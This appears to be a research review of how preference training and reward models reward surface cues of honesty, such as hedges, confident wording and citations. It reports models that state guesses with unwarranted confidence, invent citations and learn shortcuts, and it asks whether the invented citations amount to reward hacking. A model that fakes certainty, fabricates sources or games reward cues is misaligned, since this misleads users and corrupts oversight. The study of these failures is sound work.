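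The word "generically" leaves room for an important exception. Suppose raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with honesty as the only ingredient, and a model detects honesty exactly as well as they do. The score that best fits their choices is then the raters' own score, which gives hedging no weight, however strongly hedging correlates with honesty. So in this ideal case, correlation alone is not enough to leave a lasting weight on the cue. One of the simulations by Moya and colleagues comes close to this case. The labels depended only on the causal features, and the spurious weights first overshot the values the theory predicted, then drifted down, but were still above them after 15,000 steps.

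Contrast pairs are unlikely to meet that ideal. Their labels come from the design rather than from raters who are sometimes unsure, and if a model misses some of the lies, hedging will help it predict the labels better than its judgment of honesty alone would.

### Why more data may not help

Moya and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the trained model does in use than the best possible model would. One part of the bound comes from having a limited number of training pairs, and it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The other part comes from the change in the cue between training and use, and it does not depend on the number of pairs. More pairs of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the same weights, including the weight on the cue.

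This needs a few further assumptions, mainly that answers in use are not wildly different from those in training. A weight on hedging does no damage as long as honest answers still contain more hedging than deceptive ones, but it becomes harmful if that relationship weakens or reverses.

More data does help with a different problem, which *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes. It considers a reward made up of two features that both matter, with labels that contain no errors. When both features favour the same answer, any mixture of them ranks the pair correctly, so the pair can't show how much each one should count. Only pairs in which the features disagree can do that. For normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is

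$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Honesty and the cue favor different responses in 50% of pairs if the two features are unrelated, 14% if their correlation is 0.9, and 4.5% if it is 0.99. When so few pairs separate the features, the estimated weights become unstable, and a few odd examples can shift them. Doubling the dataset would double the number of these pairs, which helps if the model can detect both features but not if it can't detect the lies.

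### Tests with the cue reversed

Language models are more complex than a weighted sum of two features, so the theory needs testing on something more realistic. Moya and colleagues first trained a small neural network to pick the better of two items. Each item had a hidden quality and a set of causal and spurious features that reflected it. A second network with random, fixed weights mixed the features so that the trained network couldn't simply read off the useful ones.

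They then tested the model on pairs in which the spurious features pointed to the worse item. It chose correctly about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did no better as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the spurious features pointed to the better item.

This is a severe test because one of the spurious features was an unusually good shortcut. Its noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the causal features, so in training it predicted quality better than any single causal feature. As with the subtle lies, relying on it was a sensible way to predict the labels. The result is therefore good evidence that more data can't remove a cue that is easier to detect than honesty, but weaker evidence about cues that are harder to detect.

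The second test used a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. The model had to choose the better of two hotels, each described in a paragraph. The right answer depended on features such as price, distance, star rating and amenities. The descriptions also gave the building's age, lobby size, number of employees and other details that had no effect on the right answer. In the training data these details were almost perfectly correlated with quality (0.99), so the better hotel nearly always had the newer building and the bigger lobby.

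After DPO training on 5,000 pairs, the model had the following accuracy on three sets of 2,000 test pairs:

| Irrelevant details in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same correlation with quality as in training | 92% |
| No correlation | 74% |
| Reversed correlation | 64% |

A model that used only the relevant facts would have scored about the same on all three, while one that used only the irrelevant details would have been wrong almost every time when those details were reversed. This model is in between. It learned both something about good hotels and the cue, whereas the small network relied mostly on the cue.

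A developer who tested the model only on pairs like the training pairs would see the 92% in the first row and have no reason to suspect a problem. Moya and colleagues also tested a remedy, adding pairs of equally good answers with random labels, but the figures here come from training without it.

Choosing a hotel is quite different from being honest, because the price is in the prompt, while a lie may contradict only what the model knows. That could make honesty harder to learn than hotel quality, which would favour the cue, but the experiment can't show whether it does. The hotel model was also tiny by 2026 standards, and its training set had a fixed size, so the evidence that accuracy stays flat as data grows comes from the simpler models.

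### Supervised fine-tuning compared with DPO

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve planting a cue such as hedging in pairs of honest and deceptive answers, training a model on them, and then reversing the cue. In the closest experiment, reported in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) planted a cue in multiple-choice questions. Neither they nor Moya and colleagues trained a model to be honest.

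Jia and Wu trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 everyday-knowledge questions from a dataset called CommonsenseQA. In each question, the correct option carried the note "(Reward: 5)" and every wrong option carried "(Reward: 0)". They used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce a given answer and involves no rejected answer. Every training answer was correct.

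When Jia and Wu moved the "(Reward: 5)" note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained on the same questions without notes chose it 12% to 16% of the time. When Jia and Wu removed the notes, the models trained with them still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so they had learned the task as well as the cue, but followed the cue when it was present. Replacing "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" during training worked just as well, so the effect didn't depend on the meaning of "Reward". An instruction to ignore the note made almost no difference to the two models that received it, although Jia and Wu tried only one wording.

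The same recipe had a different effect on mathematics. Jia and Wu turned the word problems in GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics, into multiple-choice questions and varied how often the note marked the correct option. The answer that the model learned to give was always correct, as before. They then measured accuracy without any notes:

| How often the note was right in training | Accuracy without notes, across the three models |
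|---|---|
| 50% | 81–87% |
| 90% | 67–81% |
| 98% | 53–61% |
| 100% | 32–41% |

Here the models learned the cue partly at the expense of the task. The two-feature example suggests that this happened because, once the cue gives the right answer, training puts little pressure on a model to learn anything else. But the mathematics questions also differed in format and training settings, and Jia and Wu decline to say which difference was responsible.

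How often the note was wrong in training strongly affected whether models followed it. On science questions from another dataset, ARC-Challenge, a model trained with a note that was always right followed a misleading note in 95% of cases, compared with 5% when the training note was right half the time. In the mathematics experiment, the models went from mostly ignoring the note to mostly following it when its reliability reached roughly 86% to 94%. These thresholds probably don't carry over to hedging, but the pattern is encouraging for anyone building contrast pairs, since a cue that fails often enough may have little effect.

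Jia and Wu ran DPO on one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, with the correct letter as the chosen answer and a wrong letter as the rejected one. When the note marked a wrong option, the model scored that option's letter highest in 99% of cases after supervised fine-tuning, 81% after DPO with $\beta$ at 0.05, and 62% after DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1. Without any notes, the same wrong options scored highest in 6%, 6% and 14% of cases, respectively.

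It is too early to conclude that DPO resists cues better than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the DPO model closer to its starting point, which can limit what it learns about the task as well as the cue. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, the model scored option A highest on every question, with or without notes, so the measurement was useless. The DPO results are also based on the scores of single letters, because Jia and Wu's short test cut the models off while they were still reasoning, before they had finished answers to measure.

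Even a model trained only on general instructions, which had never seen a note in training, followed the misleading note in 60% of its answers. Some of the models' dependence on notes may therefore have been there from the start. Training on questions without notes may suppress it, while training with notes may leave it in place.

The notes in this experiment are part of the question, while hedges and apologies are part of the answer, and that changes how supervised fine-tuning compares with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers teaches a model to reproduce all of their wording, including the hedges, even if the deceptive answers hedge just as much. DPO trains on the difference between the honest answer and the rejected one, so if both contain "I think", the phrase cancels out, at least in a model that scores answers by adding up features. Because DPO reinforces only what distinguishes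 the two answers, what it teaches depends more on how the deceptive answers were written.

### Mislabeled pairs and an accidental hedging cue

Mistakes in the labels can strengthen a model's reliance on surface features. In contrast pairs, this could happen if some of the "deceptive" answers were what the model believed. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences, after randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in some pairs. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped, which left them with no information.

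Random labels can't teach a model that longer answers are better, because the chosen and rejected answers have the same length on average. In the two-feature example, the first step would be zero. The link with length must come from somewhere else, perhaps the model's initial weights, and it shows up when there is no real preference to learn. This differs from learning a cue that the labels support, but the result is similar for the developer, who gets scores that look meaningful and partly measure length.

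*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models that learn to prefer harmful answers, comes closest to an experiment on hedging, though unintentionally. It included a control model trained on pairs in which the politer answer won. The politer answers were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedges, and 41% of them had an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected answers did.

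The researchers then checked whether the control model had learned to favor hedges, although nobody had set out to teach it anything about them. On a separate set of pairs, they compared how much higher the chosen answer scored than the other answer with how many more hedges it contained. The correlation was 0.07 before this training and 0.26 after it. The control model also scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the test pairs. The researchers suggest hedging may be why, since the harmful answers in that test contained more hedges on average. But a correlation of 0.26 is modest, and the chosen answers also differed in politeness and length, so hedging may not have been the cause.

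## When does hedging show honesty, and when does it only sound honest?

A hedge is honest when it reflects the model's own uncertainty, so a reward model is sometimes right to favour hedges. If a model is unsure when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, "I think it was 1937" is more honest than stating the year flatly. The same "I think" is misleading if the model has no doubt about the year, and it tells the reader nothing if the model adds it to every answer. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) calls hedging with no doubt behind it "performed hesitancy" and points out that earlier research on hedging did not separate it from genuine signs of uncertainty.

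### Two models with the same number of hedges

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Each can answer 70 of them correctly, and each hedges on 30. Model A hedges on exactly the 30 it can't answer correctly. Model B hedges at random, so on average it hedges on 21 questions it can answer correctly and 9 it can't.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers in total | 30 | 30 |
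| Hedge rate on the 70 known questions | 0% | 30% |
| Hedge rate on the 30 unknown questions | 100% | 30% |
| Guesses stated plainly | 0 | 21 |

Anyone who only counts hedges gets 30 for both models. The difference appears when the two hedge rates are side by side. If $u$ is the hedge rate on unknown questions and $k$ the rate on known ones, the chance that a random unknown question draws more hedging than a random known one, with ties counted as half, is

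$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{u-k}{2}$$

This gives 1 for Model A and 0.5 for Model B. A model that hedges on all 100 questions or on none of them also gets 0.5.

Model B's 21 plain guesses are also a problem, because people read a plain statement as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI's answers, then asked them whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants relied on nearly 90% of the answers that opened with an expression of certainty and nearly 90% of those that opened plainly, with words such as "The answer is", but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones.

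Real models seem to be closer to Model B. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, and two people rated how certain each answer sounded. The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The formula gives an AUC of 0.57 for those rates, and Sadi and colleagues got 0.56 with a three-level scale of certainty.

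Wrong answers are only a rough proxy for unsure ones, though, because a model can believe something false. So we can't count all of the 75% of wrong answers without a hedge as dishonest.

Another part of the same experiment tests the model's own uncertainty more directly. Sadi and colleagues asked every question a second time with a key detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The shortened question makes it clear that the model has to guess which chief is meant. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and answered the rest. The paper's figures imply that the models hedged in about 22% of those answers, compared with 14% when the detail was included. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. Some of the shortened questions still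 gave strong hints, so not every answer was a blind guess, but most of the guesses were worded as if the model knew the answer.

When models do hedge, their choice of words can be informative. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped the answers of two models by the phrase each answer contained:

| Phrase in the answer | Qwen model: correct | Llama model: correct |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 80% | 71% |
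| "I believe", "likely" | 42% | 51% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28% | 30% |
| None of these | 59% | 61% |

In both models, accuracy falls as the wording gets weaker. But the Qwen model used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers, and about four in ten of those answers were wrong.

### Reward models that penalize hedges

Ordinary preference training may be one reason why models hedge so little. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score answers to questions about capital cities. Answers with plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those that opened by stressing certainty scored 0.82, and those that opened with a hedge scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between the plain and hedged answers gives the plain answer a 99.7% chance of being preferred.

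The people who labelled that reward model's data had a much milder preference against hedging. In those datasets, 5.02% of rejected texts contained hedges, compared with 4.47% of chosen texts. That gap is too small to explain the whole penalty, and the hedged texts may also have been worse in other ways.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence scores instead of phrases. They added a high score (7 to 10) to the end of one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to the end of another. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when people had rejected the answer. A model trained with DPO, which works as an implicit reward model, did the same.

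More recent reward models still have this problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on mathematics and general knowledge. They compared answers beginning "The answer is..." with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". In their view, a reward model that can do the task should score direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

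| Reward model | How often a hedged wrong answer beat a direct wrong one, across four datasets | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 27–39% | 9.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 6–63% | 22.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27.1 |

All five models usually preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged version of it. The one exception in twenty comparisons was the AllenAI model on the PlausibleQA dataset, where it chose the hedged version 63% of the time. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer cancelled its advantage with the Skywork Llama model, which preferred it to a direct wrong answer only 46% of the time.

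The DeBERTa model, which Zhou and colleagues had tested two years earlier, has the smallest penalty in the table. The four newer models are much better at choosing good answers in general, but hedging lowers their accuracy more. Three of the four share one training method, so the table is weak evidence of a trend.

Penalizing hedged answers might be reasonable if a reward model did so only when it could identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues tested this by separating the questions on which a reward model had ranked the direct answers correctly from those on which it had not. On MMLU, this made little difference for the Skywork Llama model. It scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when its ranking was right and 98.6% of the time when its ranking was wrong.

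### Rubrics that reward the same words

Honesty rubrics can reward hedging. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reprints a version of UltraFeedback's rubric that gives an entirely wrong answer 2 points out of 5 if it sounds unconfident and 1 if it sounds confident. This makes sense when the model is unsure, but a reward model trained on the resulting pairs may learn only that hedges score well.

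Rewarding every hedge equally can do as much damage as penalizing every hedge. If a hedge adds $b$ points to the reward of any answer, the formula behind DPO implies that ideal training multiplies the odds of hedging by $\exp(b/\beta)$ on every question, whether or not the model knows the answer.

Suppose a model initially hedges on 10% of the questions it can answer and 50% of those it can't, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows how different bonuses and penalties would change these rates.

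| Points for a hedge | Hedge rate, known questions | Hedge rate, unknown questions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 1% | 10% | 0.54 |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 0.70 |
| +0.22 | 50% | 90% | 0.70 |
| +0.44 | 90% | 99% | 0.54 |

The last model would sound far humbler than the first, but its hedges would be just as uninformative. A bonus of less than half a point is enough to cause this change in tone, because a small $\beta$ magnifies small differences in reward.

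It is still uncertain whether honesty pairs have this effect. To find out, I would need an experiment that trained a model on pairs from an honesty rubric and then measured how often it hedged on questions it could and could not answer. No such experiment seems to exist.

 

The closest evidence concerns "I don't know" rather than "I think". Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. This made the model more likely to invent answers to questions that have none. They then tried several ways of restoring its honesty and measured the results in two ways. One was F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. The other was the refusal gap, the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable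 ones, which is $u-k$ with refusals in place of hedges. These are their results for questions about things that don't exist:

| Training | F1 | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA only | 35 | 14 |
| HotpotQA mixed with some "I don't know" examples | 67 | 1 |
| HotpotQA, then fine-tuning on "I don't know" data | 68 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, then brief fine-tuning and DPO on "I don't know" pairs | 70 | 14 |

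The mixed training nearly doubled the model's F1 score for honesty, but a model that refuses every question would score 67 if half of the questions were unanswerable. The refusal gap was 1 point, which suggests that the model learned to refuse almost every question.

The DPO results are less clear. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, DPO widened the refusal gap on all five honesty tests, though by less than 3 points on three of them. After fine-tuning on medical questions, it narrowed the gap on four of the five. On one of those four, F1 rose from 67 to 73 while the gap fell from 48 points to 34. But in all ten comparisons, the gap was wider after DPO than after fine-tuning on "I don't know" data alone, so the preference pairs may have made the refusals better targeted.

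This is good evidence that training on admissions of ignorance can produce indiscriminate refusals, and that a common score can hide the problem. It is weaker evidence about hedging, because the data did not come from an honesty rubric and refusing to answer is more drastic than saying "probably".

### What a model knows but doesn't express

Shi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell from the fine-tuned model's internal activity whether a question had an answer. The probes worked well at every layer. Probes trained on the model before fine-tuning still worked after it, without adjustment. The model apparently still had the information it needed to admit ignorance, even though its answers had become less honest.

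They add that the model's honesty recovered after only 60 training updates on "I don't know" data, too few to teach it much about the limits of its knowledge. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can also learn to refuse everything in 60 updates. On questions with false premises, the full training raised F1 from 57 to 69 but reduced the refusal gap from 23 points to 21.

The probes could also be detecting only that a question with a false premise reads oddly, which would not show that the model recognizes its own ignorance.

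Shi and colleagues propose a more targeted method. They look for neurons that matter for honesty, matter little for the new task, and changed a lot during fine-tuning. They restore these neurons' earlier weights, with a correction so that the neurons still work with the rest of the network. This took 256 examples and changed about 20% of the parameters. For questions about things that don't exist, the refusal gap rose from 14 points to 36, and accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.7% before, 30.3% after). The gap widened on eight of the ten tests and narrowed on both tests with false premises. Because the method copies weights from the earlier model, its success doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model had kept the ability by itself.

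### Hedges that follow the model's own answers

If a model contains information about its own uncertainty, developers can try to train it to put that information into words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It needs only the model itself and a list of questions, without correct answers.

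The method samples ten answers to each question and checks how often they contradict one another. An answer's confidence is the share of the other nine that are compatible with it. A fixed table then converts the number into a phrase, based on research into how people interpret such phrases. Another language model works the phrase into the sentence. If a model names three different directors for the same film, for example, the training data would look like this:

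| Director named | Times in ten samples | Agreement with the other nine | Training sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 7 | 0.67 | "It is likely that Allen directed it." |
| Baker | 2 | 0.11 | "It is almost impossible that Baker directed it." |
| Cole | 1 | 0 | "It is impossible that Cole directed it." |

All ten sentences go into the training data, so the model should keep naming each director about as often as before and learn only which phrase to attach. Oddly, one trained model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of cases. Eikema and colleagues also tried another set of phrases, including "maybe" and "good chance", which worked slightly better, so the method doesn't depend on particular words.

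They measured success with a faithfulness score. An answer's score is 1 minus the distance between how certain the answer sounds and how consistent the model's samples are, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged the scores within ten bands of consistency and then across the bands, so that each band counts equally. Training raised the average from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 8B, from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo2 7B and from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo2 13B. Asking the original models to express uncertainty raised it only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

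Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. The formula gives 0.5 to a model that always sounds certain, but a model that put "It is possible" in every answer would get about 0.75, so blanket hedging could nearly match the trained models. They also published how often OLMo2 13B used each phrase after training, and it used a wide range. If it had used the same phrases at random, it would have scored roughly 0.63, so its score of 0.78 reflects hedges that vary with its uncertainty.

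OLMo2 13B's accuracy fell slightly on three sets of questions, from 23.6% to 21.9%, from 44.7% to 41.4% and from 66.1% to 65.7%.

Eikema and colleagues point out that a model can still be confidently wrong, and that they tested only short factual questions. The method would also label a lie "certain" if the model told it in all ten samples, so consistency is a fair guide to what a model believes only when the model has no reason to lie.

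In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model's wording separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They collected people's ratings of thousands of hedged sentences and used them to train a small model that turns a sentence into a confidence score. People don't always agree on these ratings, and Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

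They tested ten models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and counted a refusal as zero confidence. With an ordinary prompt, the AUC averaged 0.56, about the same as in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised the AUC for all ten, to an average of 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5 rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Evidently, most of these models could express more of their uncertainty than they did by default.

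Tao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to hedge without being told to. As in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the consistency of the model's samples determined how strongly to hedge. But the training sentences came from stronger models and contained the correct answer whether or not Qwen had known it. The AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a different set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. The average gap on SimpleQA between the confidence in the wording and the accuracy barely changed, from 78 points to 76.

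One research team chose supervised fine-tuning over DPO because they wanted the model to express its uncertainty, not to "select preferred uncertain tones". Preference pairs can avoid that problem if they tie confidence to the answer. Leng and colleagues built such pairs by writing two versions of each answer, one stating high confidence and one stating low. The high-confidence version is labelled as preferred if people had chosen the answer, and the low-confidence version if they had rejected it. High confidence is therefore preferred in exactly half of the pairs, so a reward model can predict the label only by also judging the answer. On school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained this way had a calibration error 6.4 points lower than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. But the labels reflect which answer people preferred, so the model learns to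 sound confident about good answers, which may not be the ones it believes.

### Counting guesses instead of hedges

Another way to measure honesty about ignorance is to ignore hedging words and count how often a model guesses. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this with questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A separate net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives refusals zero.

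Models A and B illustrate this if they decline the questions they would have hedged on and all of B's remaining guesses are wrong. A third model declines every question.

| | Model A | Model B | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 49 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Declined | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Guessing rate | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Net score | 70 | 28 | 0 |

Unlike a count of refusals, the guessing rate separates A from B. But it can't separate A from a model that never answers, so it only makes sense alongside accuracy or the net score.

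Leading models differed widely on this measure in late 2026, and knowing more answers evidently doesn't make a model more willing to admit when it lacks one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Carbon also had the best net score, 54, so it did not achieve its low rate by declining every question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which together imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right.

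The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose only modestly. These figures predate version 1.1 of the test, which dropped the easiest questions, so they are not comparable with those for Gemini and Claude. The rate also counts wrong answers that the model believes, but a 41-point fall with little change in accuracy suggests that the newer model mostly became more likely to decline to answer.

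## What do citations, length, formatting and tone add to the appearance of honesty?

Anyone can check a citation against a source outside the model, while a hedge can only be compared with what the model believes. But few readers check citations, and an invented court case looks just like a real one on the page, so a rater who doesn't look it up may reward both equally.

### When models invent sources

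Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested when models make up citations. The study was pre-registered, which means that Naboulsi recorded the predictions and the planned analysis before querying any model. Its 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medicine, with 300 questions of each of these kinds:

- **Well known.** The source is widely cited, and a competent model should be able to recall it.
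- **Obscure but real.** The source exists, but only 2 to 49 other works cite it, so the model has probably not memorized it.
- **Unanswerable.** No such source exists, so any citation that a model offers as the answer is fake. Naboulsi searched four databases to make sure.

The twelve models came from three open families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family included a base model, trained only to predict text, and three post-trained versions, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and at final release.

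Every model answered every question with four prompts. One was the question alone. Another added a request for at least two academic citations, and a third said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The last asked for a long, thorough answer but didn't mention sources. Naboulsi checked the citations in the 43,200 answers against databases, then had a language model with web search examine any they couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation, so answers without citations didn't count as fabricated.

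These are the estimated shares of fabricated answers:

| | Question alone | With a request for citations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.5 |

The request raised fabrication in post-trained models by 47.8 points relative to base models. After Naboulsi added three more models, this difference fell to 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained models hardly changed, but the fall in base models shrank to 1.8 points because fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7% in the new base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Naboulsi doesn't know why it behaves like a post-trained model.

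The other base models' low rates of fake citations don't show that they are honest, because a model that rarely cites anything has few chances to cite something fake. Across all prompts, the OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final release.

Length alone doesn't explain the effect of asking for citations. The request may also lead to a longer answer, with more room for invented sources, but post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points less often when asked for a long answer than when asked for citations.

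That figure comes from a corrected analysis. The original plan accepted any citation that the databases had matched to a real work, but a manual check of 20 matches found that only 12 were right. Naboulsi then had 6,852 of these citations judged again. Without the correction, the difference is 12.6 points, which still supports the same conclusion.

Part of the effect comes from the number of citations, because an answer counts as containing a fabrication if even one citation is fake. If each citation independently has a 50% chance of being fake, an answer with one citation has a 50% chance of being counted, and an answer with two has a 75% chance. Across all twelve models, answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for citations and 0.97 when it asked for a long answer. With fifteen models, asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained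 models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced this ratio to 2.28.

The differences are also more reliable than the rates. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labeled alone, the automatic checks flagged 78% of the fakes, and 78% of the citations they flagged were fake.

### A judge that counts sources

Naboulsi also built a simple statistical judge that used only four features of an answer: the number of citations, how closely they followed a standard format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the publication names looked. Naboulsi deliberately gave it no information about whether the sources existed. After training on answers from Tülu 3, the judge compared 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final release. It chose the final release's answer 86% of the time.

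The judge's preference for the final release fell from 86% to 51.6% among pairs with equal numbers of citations, and Naboulsi concludes that the judge was rewarding quantity. Quantity probably does explain most of the preference. But 856 of the 904 equal pairs were ties, and the judge chose the final release in 38 of the other 48, so format and plausible names may also matter when there are citations to compare.

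This experiment shows that a judge who counts sources would favour the models that invent more of them, but it can't show that any reward model in use does so.

### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on the obscure questions. A model can't recall a source for either an obscure question or an unanswerable one, so if poor memory were the only cause of fabrication, the model should behave similarly on both. If training had rewarded models for looking well sourced, fabrication should rise most where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, which Naboulsi took to be the obscure questions.

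Fabrication on obscure questions rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as steeply on well-known ones. With twelve models, each stage of post-training raised the odds of fabrication 9% more on obscure questions than on well-known ones. With fifteen models, it raised them 7% less. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve models and an 83% chance with fifteen, so the second null result is stronger evidence against such an effect.

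The timing of the rise also counts against theories that blame preference pairs, because most of the rise came before these models were trained on any. The odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base models after supervised fine-tuning, 17 times after DPO, and still 17 times in the final releases.

Naboulsi's rival explanation is that post-trained models do what people ask. A model that has learned to comply with requests but can't look anything up will invent two sources when someone asks for two, even if training never rewarded fake ones. The prompt for a long answer rules out length as the cause, but not obedience. Obedience also fits the rise across all kinds of questions. Naboulsi therefore considers it possible but unproven that this is reward hacking, meaning a high score on a measure at the expense of what the measure is for. Settling the matter would require an experiment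 that changes the reward during training.

A fake citation isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may not know that the source doesn't exist. Naboulsi looked for signs of such knowledge in Tülu 3 8B. A probe trained on the model's internal activity at its own citations distinguished fake ones from real ones on new questions, with an AUC of 0.89. A probe trained on true and false statements in general scored 0.43, which was no better than chance. The model's internal activity at citations therefore correlates with fabrication, but the correlation could reflect something as simple as how familiar a title is.

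### Who rewards citations?

Ordinary users seem to reward citations without checking them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from AI systems with web search, and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. In a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these conversations, the coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. A lead of either size gives an answer a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. These are correlations, so the answers with more citations may also have been better in other ways.

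Experts who could open the sources were more demanding. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of AI answers to scientific questions, judged by researchers. For each standard deviation by which an answer led in number of citations, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 points. A similar lead in the variety of its sources raised that chance by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, the changes were −6.5 and +11.7 points, and a mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list was associated with a drop of 10.1 points. The analysis held length and content constant, which may explain some of the contrast with ordinary users.

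Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same answers without access to the sources. Unlike the experts, the models did not clearly penalize mismatched reference lists. The researchers then deliberately damaged the lists. Wrong years and scrambled titles lowered an answer's chance of winning by between 5.9 and 20.1 points, while swapping the links, so that titles no longer led to the right pages, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges evidently reacted much more to the text of a reference than to whether its link was correct. Oddly, a random wrong year in the past lowered an answer's chance of winning more than an impossible year in the future.

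Fake citations can also make a judge choose a wrong answer over a right one. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, built 500 pairs for each of three cues. The wrong answer had fabricated citations and scholarly language, an assertive tone, or professional formatting. The correct answer was plain, except in the pairs about tone, where it was hesitant. The table shows how often each judge still picked the correct answer:

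| Judge | Fake citations | Assertive tone | Professional formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 92% | 95% |
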